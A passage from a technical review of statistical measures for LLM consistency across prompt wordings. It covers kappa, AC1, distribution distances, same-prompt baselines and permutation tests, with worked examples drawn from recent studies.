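Raw agreement is 98.4%. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, so kappa is 0.0038 / 0.0198 = 0.19. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198, so AC1 is 0.98. Agreement on compliances alone, which ignores the shared refusals, is (2 × 2) / (10 + 10) = 0.20. The table shows how these measures change with the number of shared compliances.

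| Shared compliances | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on compliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0.980 | 0 |
| 2 of 10 | 98.4% | 0.19 | 0.984 | 0.20 |
| 5 of 10 | 99.0% | 0.49 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

Some researchers would say that prevalence, the overall frequency of a label, distorts kappa here. If the model had complied with 500 requests in each wording and still given different answers to 16, kappa would have been 0.97 instead of 0.19. Someone who saw only the 0.19 might think the model answers almost at random, when it refuses 98.2% of the requests both times.

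Others would say that kappa correctly shows that the rare answers are unstable. If a developer tested only the first wording and blocked the 10 requests that got through, 8 of the 10 that get through in the second wording would still do so. When a label is very rare, kappa nearly equals agreement on that label, because shared refusals add little beyond chance agreement.

Raw agreement and AC1 are also easy to inflate. Suppose the test had only 100 requests, including the 18 that the model complies with at least once. Raw agreement would be 84%, AC1 0.80 and kappa 0.11. Adding 900 requests that the model always refuses would raise raw agreement to 98.4% and AC1 to 0.98, but kappa only to 0.19.

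Raw agreement and AC1 show how often answers change over the whole set of requests, while kappa shows whether the rare answers recur. Tests on harmful requests are run to find the rare answers, so reporting only an AC1 of 0.98 would be misleading. Reporting the four counts (2, 8, 8 and 982) avoids this, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

Small counts also make kappa unstable. One more shared compliance would raise it from 0.19 to 0.29. Murin therefore left out of the medians any field with fewer than 10 "yes" votes across all the prompts. This excluded one field, lack of social support, and left 48 kappas per model. The rule is lenient, since ten votes from three prompts is only three or four notes per prompt. At that count, a single note could change kappa by about 0.3 with the merged labels. The rule also keeps the rarest findings out of the medians, though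 a researcher could at least report their counts.

A single item can change an agreement coefficient even more when people check whether rewordings are equivalent. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) edited personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, and two reviewers checked 100 of the edits. One reviewer passed 99 and the other 95. They agreed on 94, so the edit the first reviewer rejected must not have been among the five the second rejected, and kappa was −0.02. The reviewers also passed 99 and 95 edits when asked whether the text was coherent, but this time they rejected one edit in common. Agreement was 96% and kappa was 0.32.

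van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low kappas to extreme base rates. That is a fair explanation for the overall verdict, but less so for the question of whether an edit had made unintended changes. The reviewers answered "yes" for 19 and 8 edits, and kappa was −0.04. The percentages imply that they had only one of these edits in common, when chance alone would produce one or two. They agreed on 75% of the edits, but there is no sign that they were detecting the same faults.

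An extreme case comes from Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six models judged 300 responses, each in six languages, to requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance. Command-A's verdicts on whether a response was a refusal had an agreement of 99.89% and an alpha of 0.00. One deviating verdict out of 1,800 would produce these figures. Gemini-2.5-Flash had almost the same agreement, 99.88%, but an alpha of 0.86, which means the few refusals it found were mostly the same ones in every language. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, so the expected disagreement is zero and alpha is undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw agreement together with a chance-corrected coefficient.

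### How far wordings resemble raters

Random sampling limits how high kappa can go. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 to half the questions and with probability 0.1 to the other half, and rewording a question doesn't change these probabilities. Two sampled answers to the same question agree 82% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64, even though the model is fully invariant to wording.

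A tester can find the highest kappa to expect between two wordings by running each wording twice and calculating its repeat-run kappa, κ_A for one wording and κ_B for the other. If the answers are yes/no and yes is equally common under both wordings, the expected kappa between wordings cannot exceed √(κ_A κ_B). A kappa of 0.60 between wordings is close to the maximum if both repeat-run kappas are 0.64, but if both are 1, the same 0.60 means that wording clearly affects the answers.

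Suppose that, in the example of the 1,000 harmful requests, the model has a 20% chance of complying with each of 50 requests in either wording and always refuses the other 950. On average, it will comply with 10 requests per wording and with 2 in both wordings. These are the numbers in the example, so a model unaffected by wording can have a kappa of 0.19. Its answers to the 50 requests still vary, but the variation is due to chance rather than rewording.

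Murin set the temperature to zero and concluded that sampling could not explain the disagreements, but reruns by Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that this setting does not guarantee repeatable answers. Murin also reported no kappa for repeated runs on the same input, so there is no measured upper limit against which to compare the median kappas of 0.69 and 0.68.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva did repeat their prompts. In three runs of the same prompt, the models' verdicts on who was to blame varied for 8.3% of the dilemmas on average, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. When the researchers instead changed the order or placement of the instructions, agreement was 67.6% and kappa was 0.55. The second test used a sample with more of the verdicts that flip easily, so its repeat-run disagreement was probably above 8.3%. Even so, repetition is unlikely to account for a disagreement of 32%.

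Raters are also supposed to work independently. Murin found that prompt C often diverged from A and B, so an automated procedure had gpt-5.4 rewrite it, which reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. This is like letting one doctor revise their criteria after seeing where the other two disagree. Median kappa was 0.70 both on the notes used for this tuning and on 150 new ones, so the agreement carries over to new notes, but a fourth prompt from another engineer might agree less well with these three.

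When two doctors independently make the same diagnosis, their agreement is some evidence that it is correct. Agreement between a model's answers to different wordings is weaker evidence, because the same model answers each time and can repeat its mistakes. Murin also compared the two models' answers to the same prompt. The median kappas were between 0.32 and 0.43, far below the 0.69 between prompts. Where the models differ on a field with a definite answer, at least one of them is wrong, however consistently it answers across the three prompts.

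### Training a model to agree with itself

Agreement can also serve as a training target. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on its own majority answers. The model answers each question in several prompt templates, and if more than half of the answers match, that answer becomes the training label for every template. The method also shifts the probabilities for dissenting or less confident templates towards those of the most confident templates in the majority. It skips questions without a majority and doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

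Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 templates each. Average pairwise agreement rose from 66.9% to 78.5%. Training on the majority label alone produced the same gain to within 0.1 percentage points. They reported raw agreement rather than Fleiss' kappa because of the prevalence problem.

A model can reach 100% agreement by giving everything the same label, so Hejabi and colleagues also report F1, though not accuracy. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Average F1 rose from 47.5% to 56.5%, with gains on nine of the 11 datasets. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, agreement rose from 51% to 77% and F1 from 35% to 70%. Choi's training, by contrast, raised consistency but lowered accuracy on mathematics questions.

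Agreement rose on the other two datasets, but F1 fell slightly. In one of them, WiC, the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, while F1 fell from 11.5% to 10.0%. An F1 this low suggests that the model rarely answered "yes". If it answered "yes" 8% of the time, two unrelated sets of answers would agree on 85% of the questions by chance, which only a chance-corrected coefficient would show.

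The method depends on the majority usually being right. Hejabi and colleagues found that it did not help where the original model performed poorly and its scores varied widely between templates. Users can also treat disagreement between wordings as a sign that an answer is doubtful, but the training reduces disagreement even when the majority is wrong. The researchers did not test whether the trained model's confidence still matched its chance of being right.

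## Distances between response distributions, shown on a borrower classified many times

Flip rates and agreement coefficients compare one answer with another. A tester who has many answers to each wording can instead measure how far the distribution of responses moves between wordings. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, did this for two tasks, one of them a credit decision with a known right answer.

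### One borrower, five prompts

The borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. Under the rules, which are also in the prompt, debt payments below 30% of income mean low risk, 30% to 50% means medium risk and more than 50% means high risk, with stricter treatment for missed payments. This borrower's debt payments are 40% of income, so the right answer is "Medium".

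Garcia-Lorite and Merino combined this text with five different instructions.

| Prompt | Instruction | Relation to the other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate the ratio, classify, give only the category | Equivalent to 3 and 4 |
| 2 | Classify, then explain on the next line | Same right answer, different format |
| 3 | Classify, review the ratio, give only the category | Equivalent to 1 and 4 |
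| 4 | Classify, calculate the ratio, classify the risk, give only the category | Equivalent to 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Give the ratio on one line and the category on another | Same right answer, but the calculation comes first |

All five prompts have the same right answer, so they meet the looser standard of equivalence. Only prompts 1, 3 and 4 come close to the stricter one. In prompt 5, the model writes down the ratio before it classifies the borrower and can use that number, while in prompt 2 it classifies first and explains afterwards. A difference between the responses to these two prompts could therefore come from the order of the steps rather than the phrasing.

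The researchers ran each prompt 100 times with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at three temperatures (higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely). The answers depended strongly on the prompt, and every error was a "High" that should have been "Medium". Telling the model to review the ratio did not eliminate these errors, and some alternative wordings made the problem worse. The paper charts the share of each answer but gives no distances between the five prompts' response distributions.

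The shares also depend on how the researchers map responses to categories. Some responses to prompt 2 began with "High risk" but changed to medium after stating that 40% falls in the medium range. Garcia-Lorite and Merino counted the first category in each response. If they had counted the final one, every response to prompt 2 would have been correct. Counting the first category suits a bank whose software reads only the first line, while counting the final one suits a loan officer who reads the whole response.

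In their second task, the researchers asked the model for the best music album, and this time they did report distances. At a temperature of 0.8, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of 50 runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 10%. They then put a statement about the user before the question, such as "I am American." or "I don't like Pink Floyd." Each statement adds information that could reasonably change a recommendation, so the inputs are not equivalent. The distances therefore show how the measures behave, but they are not evidence of inconsistency.

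One comparison in this task did keep the information the same. The researchers told the model in one of three ways that the user was Nigerian: in a separate prompt before the question, in the same prompt as the question, or in an uploaded file. The model named several albums when the statement came in a separate prompt, but only one album across 300 runs with each of the other two methods.

### Total variation distance

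Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_a − q_a|

The total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. When the user was American, *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell from 90% to 36% of answers and *Abbey Road* rose from 10% to 64%, so the distance was 0.54.

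The table applies this measure and three others, explained below, to the four-question example.

| Question | Chance of "yes" in each wording | Total variation | Kullback-Leibler (bits) | Jensen-Shannon (bits) | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.54 | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Borderline | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

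All four measures distinguish the borderline question from both the undecided one and the reversed one, unlike greedy decoding or a single sampled answer per wording.

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) instead uses total variation to compare a model's predictions on two questions that have the same correct label, after combining the predictions over many rephrasings of each question. A large distance can show that the same rephrasings cause different mistakes on different questions.

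### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how strongly answers drawn from p indicate, on average, that they came from p rather than q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_a log₂(p_a / q_a)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. If a rewording lowers the chance of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.59 bits with the original first and 0.99 bits with the rewording first.

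A bigger problem is that the divergence is infinite if p includes an answer that q never gives. This happens easily with samples, since an answer with a true probability of 2% is missing from 36% of samples of 50. At a temperature of 2.0, the figures from Garcia-Lorite and Merino imply that 22% of the recommendations to the Nigerian user were albums that never appeared in the baseline. A tester could replace the zeros with a small number, but the choice of number would largely determine the result. One of the new albums, which had a share of 16%, would add 1.2 bits if the tester used 0.001 and 4.9 bits with 0.0000000001.

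Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose between two wordings and shows you the model's answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information you gain from the answer about which wording was used. It ranges from 0 bits, when you learn nothing about the wording, to 1 bit, when you can always identify it.

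*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this measure to compare next-token probabilities with and without information about the user's identity. Some words, such as the first word of a film title, are likely in one case and almost impossible in the other, which can make Kullback-Leibler divergence arbitrarily large. The paper gives this measure's maximum as ln 2, or about 0.69, because it uses natural logarithms. Scores from different papers are directly comparable only if they use the same units.

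Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence can rank the same two changes differently, as they do here at a temperature of 2.0.

| User | Main change from the baseline | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | *Abbey Road* rises from 18% to 58% | 0.40 | 0.127 |
| Nigerian | 22% of answers are albums absent from the baseline | 0.22 | 0.146 |

More of the answers changed for the American user. But a new album gives more information about the condition, because it could only come from the Nigerian one, while *Abbey Road* could come from either. Total variation is better for measuring how many answers changed; Jensen-Shannon divergence puts more weight on answers that are new or have disappeared.

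Jensen-Shannon divergence also makes small shifts look very small. The probability shift on the reversed question is eight times the shift on the borderline question, but the divergence is over 70 times as large. Taking the square root reduces the ratio to about nine.

### Energy distance

Energy distance starts with a distance d between individual responses:

E = 2 × average d(x, y) − average d(x, x′) − average d(y, y′)

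Here x and x′ are responses to one wording, and y and y′ are responses to the other. The last two terms subtract the variation within each wording. For labels, d can be set to 0 when two answers match and 1 when they differ, so each average is the chance that two answers differ. On the undecided question the formula gives 2 × 0.48 − 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and on the reversed question it gives 2 × 0.82 − 0.18 − 0.18 = 1.28.

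For plain labels, energy distance has little advantage over total variation and is harder to interpret. It is more useful for responses such as texts, where d can take many values, but its usefulness then depends on how well d is chosen.

### Answers with an order

Total variation, Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon all treat labels as unordered. Suppose three wordings of a credit question produced these shares.

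| Wording | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Compared with A, wording B moves 20% of the answers from "Low" to "Medium", and wording C moves 20% from "Low" to "High". In both cases, the total variation is 0.20 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.039 bits.

Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, multiplies the share of answers that move by how far they move. For ordered categories one step apart, it is the sum of the differences between cumulative shares:

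W(p, q) = Σ |P_k − Q_k|

P_k and Q_k are the shares of answers in category k or below. The distance is 0.20 from A to B and 0.40 from A to C.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare models' answers with people's in security surveys, including answers on agreement scales. This measure ignores the order of the categories, so "strongly agree" counts as no closer to "agree" than "strongly disagree" does. Wasserstein distance would use the order, but the tester must know how far apart the categories are. If wrongly rating a borrower "High" does much more harm than wrongly rating them "Medium", equal spacing between the categories understates the harm, and a tester could calculate an expected loss instead.

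### Distance from a centroid

With more than two wordings, a tester can average the distances over all pairs or measure how far each wording's response distribution is from a common centre. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) measured distance from a centre in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* Their questions had about five paraphrases each, such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities of the answer options directly from the model.

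The centroid C is the distribution with the smallest total Jensen-Shannon divergence from all the wordings. The score for a question is the average divergence from it:

D = (1/n) Σ JS(C, p_i)

Here p_i is the distribution for wording i and n is the number of wordings.

Moore and colleagues found that large models were at least as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who answered the same kind of questions. But the comparison favours the models, because the people could only answer yes or no, so a slight change of mind could count as a complete reversal. The researchers acknowledge that they probably overestimated human inconsistency.

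These scores aren't on the same scale as divergences between pairs. On the reversed question, the two wordings are 0.53 bits apart, but each is 0.15 bits from the centroid. The scores Moore and colleagues report are probably square roots. They give a maximum of 0.46 for questions with two answers, while their formula gives 0.31 bits. Converting 0.31 bits to natural-log units and taking the square root gives 0.46, and the same calculation for three answers gives the 0.56 they report.

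Averaging also makes a single bad wording hard to spot. If a model always answers "yes" to nine wordings and always "no" to the tenth, the average divergence from the centroid is only about 0.10 bits. The tenth wording is almost 1 bit from the centroid, so a tester should report the largest divergence as well as the average.

### Responses in free text

Long responses rarely repeat word for word. In one condition of the album task, which asked for 20-word replies, 50 runs produced 50 different texts but only five albums. Two such sets of texts could have a total variation of 1 even if each album appeared equally often in both. Garcia-Lorite and Merino solved this by mapping the texts to albums by hand. Other researchers compare embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity.

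In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace one word of a prompt with a near-synonym, sample responses to both versions and use embeddings to calculate the energy distance between the two sets. In a description of a patient with breathing difficulties, they could not distinguish the effects of the five highest-scoring words from chance.

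They use cosine distance, which reduces energy distance to the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, with each embedding first scaled to length 1. Two sets with the same average therefore have an energy distance of zero even if their responses are spread out differently. With ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings, energy distance is zero only when the distributions are identical.

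*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, compares how similar responses to the original prompt are to each other with how similar they are to responses to the altered prompt. The researchers calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of similarity scores and use a permutation test to check whether it could be due to chance. Exact scores rarely repeat, so a tester has to group them into ranges first, and the width of the ranges affects the result.

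Rauba and colleagues warn that their test detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores. Those scores can miss the differences that matter most. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for participants with chest tightness. The two instructions had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the check flagged only pairs below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including those that changed a quantity.

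A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 harmless rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99 and the harmful ones between 0.83 and almost 1. Reversing an instruction may take only one changed word, so the reversal can share far more words with the original than a faithful paraphrase that replaces nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared similar numbers of words with the original, the two best embedding models gave the reversal the lower similarity score in about 80% to 90% of comparisons. These percentages are rough because each category had only ten pairs of texts.

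*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of the same problem. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, but negating the sentence gave 0.98. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that the 13 embedding models they tested also generally struggled with numerical details in financial texts, such as the difference between growth of 2% and 20%.

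A rewording might make a model recommend 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg, in otherwise identical advice. The embedding distance between the two responses could be close to zero, and smaller than the distance between two differently phrased recommendations of 5 mg. A tester who cares about the dose should extract it from each response and compare the numbers.

### Small samples exaggerate distances

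A distance cannot be negative, so random differences between samples don't cancel out when a tester averages over questions. With ten answers per wording, the total variation between the two samples averages about 0.17 for the undecided question, which has a true distance of zero, and about 0.19 for the borderline question, which has a true distance of 0.10. With 100 answers per wording, the average for the undecided question falls to about 0.06.

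The bias grows with the number of possible answers. If a model chooses evenly among ten answers, the total variation between two samples of ten responses averages 0.50 even when the wording has no effect. Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem. Two samples of ten responses to the undecided question are about 0.04 bits apart on average, around five times the true divergence for the borderline question.

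Samples of this size are common. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to describe creatures from other planets, used ten responses per model for each of five paraphrases of its prompt. Few pairs of paraphrases produced model rankings similar enough to meet the benchmark's criterion. According to the paper, sampling noise may be partly responsible.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino studied sampling error with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the answers already collected. They ran the baseline album question 300 times at a temperature of 2.0, then did the same after the statement "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon." For each sample size, they drew 1,000 samples from the 300 answers and measured each sample's total variation distance from the full set. They plotted the median distance and the width of the range containing the middle 95% of samples. Both shrank as the sample size grew,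 and the condition with the added statement varied more.

The baseline's reported entropy implies a split of about 80% to 20%. With that split, 95% of samples of 50 would be within about 0.11 of the full set, and 95% of samples of 300 within about 0.05. Detecting rare answers takes even more runs. In the second condition, the first experiment's 50 runs produced 7 different albums, while 300 runs produced 11. A bootstrap cannot reveal albums that never appeared in the 300 runs, and an answer with a probability of 0.5% has a 22% chance of never appearing in them.

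The distances reported for the user statements come from 50 runs each and have no such intervals. Garcia-Lorite and Merino treated a change of more than six percentage points in the leading album's share as notable, but two samples of 50 from the same 90/10 distribution would differ by more than that about a quarter of the time. They classified the leading album as "weakened" for a Spanish user at a temperature of 0.8, where its share was 80% instead of 90%. That difference could easily be noise, and at a temperature of 1.3 the leading album's share was exactly the same as in the baseline.

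A tester with access to the model's probabilities can avoid sampling. *Compared to What?* (2026) runs the model once on each prompt and calculates Jensen-Shannon divergence from the next-token probabilities. This works when the first token of the reply is enough to identify the answer. In the borrower experiment, it would work for prompt 1, where the reply starts with the category, but not for prompt 5, where the reply starts with the ratio.

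## The same-prompt baseline, shown on open-ended questions put to 42 models

An open-ended question has no single right answer, so a model can answer it differently each time without being inconsistent. But the mix of responses should stay the same across equivalent wordings. To check this, a tester needs a same-prompt baseline, which is how much the model's responses disagree when the tester repeats the identical prompt.

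*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) made such a comparison with 30 open-ended queries. Each query had five variants, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Create a metaphor that relates to time", and 42 models gave 20 responses to each variant. The average cosine similarity between response embeddings was 0.821 for responses to the same prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases.

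### What the gap of 0.04 supports

Two responses to different paraphrases had an average dissimilarity of 0.219, compared with 0.179 for two responses to the same prompt. The gap suggests that rewording changes responses slightly more than repetition does. Repetition accounts for about 82% of the dissimilarity across paraphrases. Without the same-prompt baseline, a reader might have attributed all of it to rewording.

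Whether 0.04 is small depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of responses, mostly to unrelated queries, had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Compared with the drop to that level, 0.04 is negligible. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison, because the responses share no topic, vocabulary or format. Pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

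On this second scale, the gap could be large. Suppose that all responses to one prompt express the same idea, and that a change of idea lowers the similarity from 0.821 to 0.71. A gap of 0.04 would then mean that 36% of the pairs of responses to different paraphrases express different ideas. This calculation is rough because the two teams used different models and query sets. It is also possible that the ideas are the same and only the style differs, for example because "compose" prompts a more literary response than "write".

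Embeddings cannot show which of these happened. In one pair of responses about the Nissan R390, a racing car, the first said that Nissan built it for rally racing with a 2.6-litre engine, while the second said it was built for the 24 Hours of Le Mans with a 3.5-litre engine. Their similarity was still 0.855, higher than the average for responses to the same prompt.

The average also doesn't show how the gap varies between queries. The gap could be 0.04 on all 30 queries, or 0.40 on three and zero on the other 27.

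The comparison is easier to interpret when the ideas in the responses are labelled. Jiang and colleagues show that Llama-3.1-8B compared time to a river under all five wordings, but they chose this example to illustrate repetition, and it is weak evidence about the effect of wording. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected to a single wording. If a model mentions a river 90% of the time whatever the wording, all five responses will mention one about 59% of the time. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% under one wording would take many more responses per wording.

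### Subtracting the baseline from a flip rate

For labelled answers, the tester can calculate exactly how much of the flip rate comes from chance. With p and q again as the probabilities of "yes" under two wordings, the flip rate between wordings is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two answers to the first wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two answers to the second differ with probability 2q(1 − q). The same-prompt baseline is the mean of the two:

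p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the baseline from the flip rate between wordings leaves the excess flip rate:

excess = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The excess is therefore the squared difference between the two probabilities, so it is zero only when they are equal. Here is the calculation for the four-question example.

| Question | Chance of "yes" in each wording | Flip rate between wordings | Same-prompt baseline | Excess |
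|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0 |
| Undecided | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reversed | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Borderline | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.475 | 0.3125 | 0.1625 |

The undecided and borderline questions both have an excess near zero. About two thirds of the average flip rate was chance.

Squaring shrinks small shifts, so the borderline question's shift of 0.10 becomes 0.01. The square root of the average excess is 0.40, which is back on the probability scale but depends mostly on the reversed question. The average shift, which is also the average total variation distance, is 0.225. The excess is more useful for explaining how much of an observed flip rate is due to wording.

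The baseline must include both wordings. If the tester repeats only the original prompt and subtracts its flip rate, the result is (q − p)(1 − 2p), which can be zero or negative even when the wording has a large effect. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time to the original and every time to the rewording. The flip rate between wordings is 0.50, and the original's own flip rate is also 0.50, so the difference is zero. The rewording's own flip rate is zero, so averaging the two gives a baseline of 0.25 and the correct excess of 0.25.

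### Answers with more than two categories

With several possible answers, two draws differ unless they happen to match. The flip rate between wordings is 1 − Σ p_a q_a, and the two same-prompt rates are 1 − Σ p_a² and 1 − Σ q_a². The excess is then

excess = ½ Σ (p_a − q_a)²

If the distance between two answers is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, the energy distance is Σ (p_a − q_a)², so the excess is half the energy distance. The gap of 0.04 between the embedding similarities is also half an energy distance, calculated with cosine distance.

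The excess can be misleadingly small for questions with many answers. Suppose a model spreads its metaphors evenly over ten ideas in one wording and over ten different ideas in another. Responses to the two wordings never match, so the flip rate is 1. Responses to the same wording match 10% of the time, so the baseline is 0.90 and the excess is 0.10, even though the total variation distance is 1. A tester should therefore report the flip rate and the baseline along with the excess. In this example, those two figures show that agreement fell from 10% to zero.

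Small samples inflate most distances on average, but not the excess. The tester compares each answer with all the answers to the other wording and all the other answers to its own wording, but never with itself. Suppose seven of ten answers to one wording are "yes", five of ten answers to the other are "yes", and the rest are "no". Of the 100 pairs across wordings, 50 differ. Within the wordings, 21 of 45 pairs and 25 of 45 pairs differ, which average to a baseline of 0.511. The estimated excess is 0.500 − 0.511 = −0.011.

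An estimate of the excess can be negative even though the true excess cannot. The tester should keep the negative values when averaging over questions, because they cancel the positive errors on other questions. Replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias.

### Testing whether the responses differ

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, by Rauba and colleagues, turns the comparison with a baseline into a formal test for free text. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has five steps:

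1. Sample k responses to the original prompt and k to the altered prompt, and convert each response to an embedding.
2. Calculate the similarity between every two responses to the original. These within-prompt similarities show how much responses vary by chance.
3. Calculate the similarity between each response to the original and each response to the altered prompt. These are the cross-prompt similarities.
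4. Measure how far apart the two sets of similarities are, normally with Jensen-Shannon divergence. This is the effect size.
5. Pool the 2k responses, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate the effect size. Repeat this many times and count how often a random division produces an effect at least as large as the real one.

The last step is a permutation test. If the alteration has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt produced which response, and the real division of responses between the two prompts should look like a random one. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where B is the number of random divisions and c is the number of those with an effect at least as large as the real one. Rauba and colleagues shuffle responses rather than similarities because each response contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent. Shuffling requires no further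 calls to the model.

For example, a model might answer "yes" four times to one wording and "no" four times to another. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four, and only two of them separate every "yes" from every "no", so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With three answers per wording, it would be 2/20, or 0.10, so even a complete reversal would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

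In their main case study, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question preceded by a role, such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian". They expected four medical roles to leave the responses unchanged and four other roles to change them.

| Model | Medical roles with a significant change | Other roles with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
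| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust, but their evidence is fairly weak. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, matched the researchers' expectations better than GPT-4 did. The seven smaller models had significant changes in 7 of 28 tests with medical roles, compared with 0 of 8 for the two large ones. If the true rate were 25% for every model, eight tests would produce no significant result about 10% of the time. The researchers also ran 72 tests, and at a threshold of 0.05 about four would be significant by chance. They recommend a stricter threshold when testing many alterations, but the stars in their results mark significance at the ordinary thresholds.

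The effect sizes need their own baseline. For GPT-4, the doctor role had an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant, and the robot role had one of 0.15. Sampling alone can produce values of this size, so 0.22 doesn't mean that 22% of the responses changed. Subtracting the average effect size of the random divisions would make the results easier to interpret.

### Why a non-significant result does not prove invariance

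A non-significant result is not enough to show that a model is stable. Phi-3-mini looks as robust as GPT-4 on the medical roles alone, but the test did not detect a change from the comedian role either, so it may have been unable to detect much for this model. Similarly, no role produced a significant change when the prompt had 800 tokens or more.

A test can miss a real difference if the sample is small. With 20 answers per wording, a conventional test would detect the shift on the borderline question only about one time in ten. A tester can check for missed differences by including alterations that ought to change the response. In a second case study on heart-disease advice, Rauba and colleagues altered details that should not affect the advice, such as the patient's name, and details that should, such as cholesterol level. They then compared how often each model's responses changed in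 the two groups. Phi-3 did best when they allowed false alarms on 1% of the harmless changes, and Mistral-7B did best when they allowed 5%.

Whether a role produces a significant change also depends on the embedding model and the distance measure. In one set of tests, none of the four medical roles produced a significant change with the embedding model Ada, but all four did with three other embedding models. Switching from Jensen-Shannon divergence to energy distance also made all four changes significant. The comedian and child roles still had the largest effects in most of these comparisons.

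The method can also miss a change in behaviour, because step 2 uses only the responses to the original prompt. Suppose the original prompt produces two treatment plans equally often and the altered prompt always produces the first one. About half of the pairs match in both sets of similarities, so the effect size is close to zero. Energy distance avoids this error by including the variation among the responses to each prompt.

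A tester who wants to claim invariance should decide in advance how large an excess would be acceptable, such as 0.01. The claim is justified if the whole confidence interval for the excess lies below that limit. With a small sample, the interval will be wide and the claim will fail. In an ordinary significance test, a small sample makes a non-significant result more likely, which the tester could mistake for evidence of invariance.

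### Greedy or sampled answers

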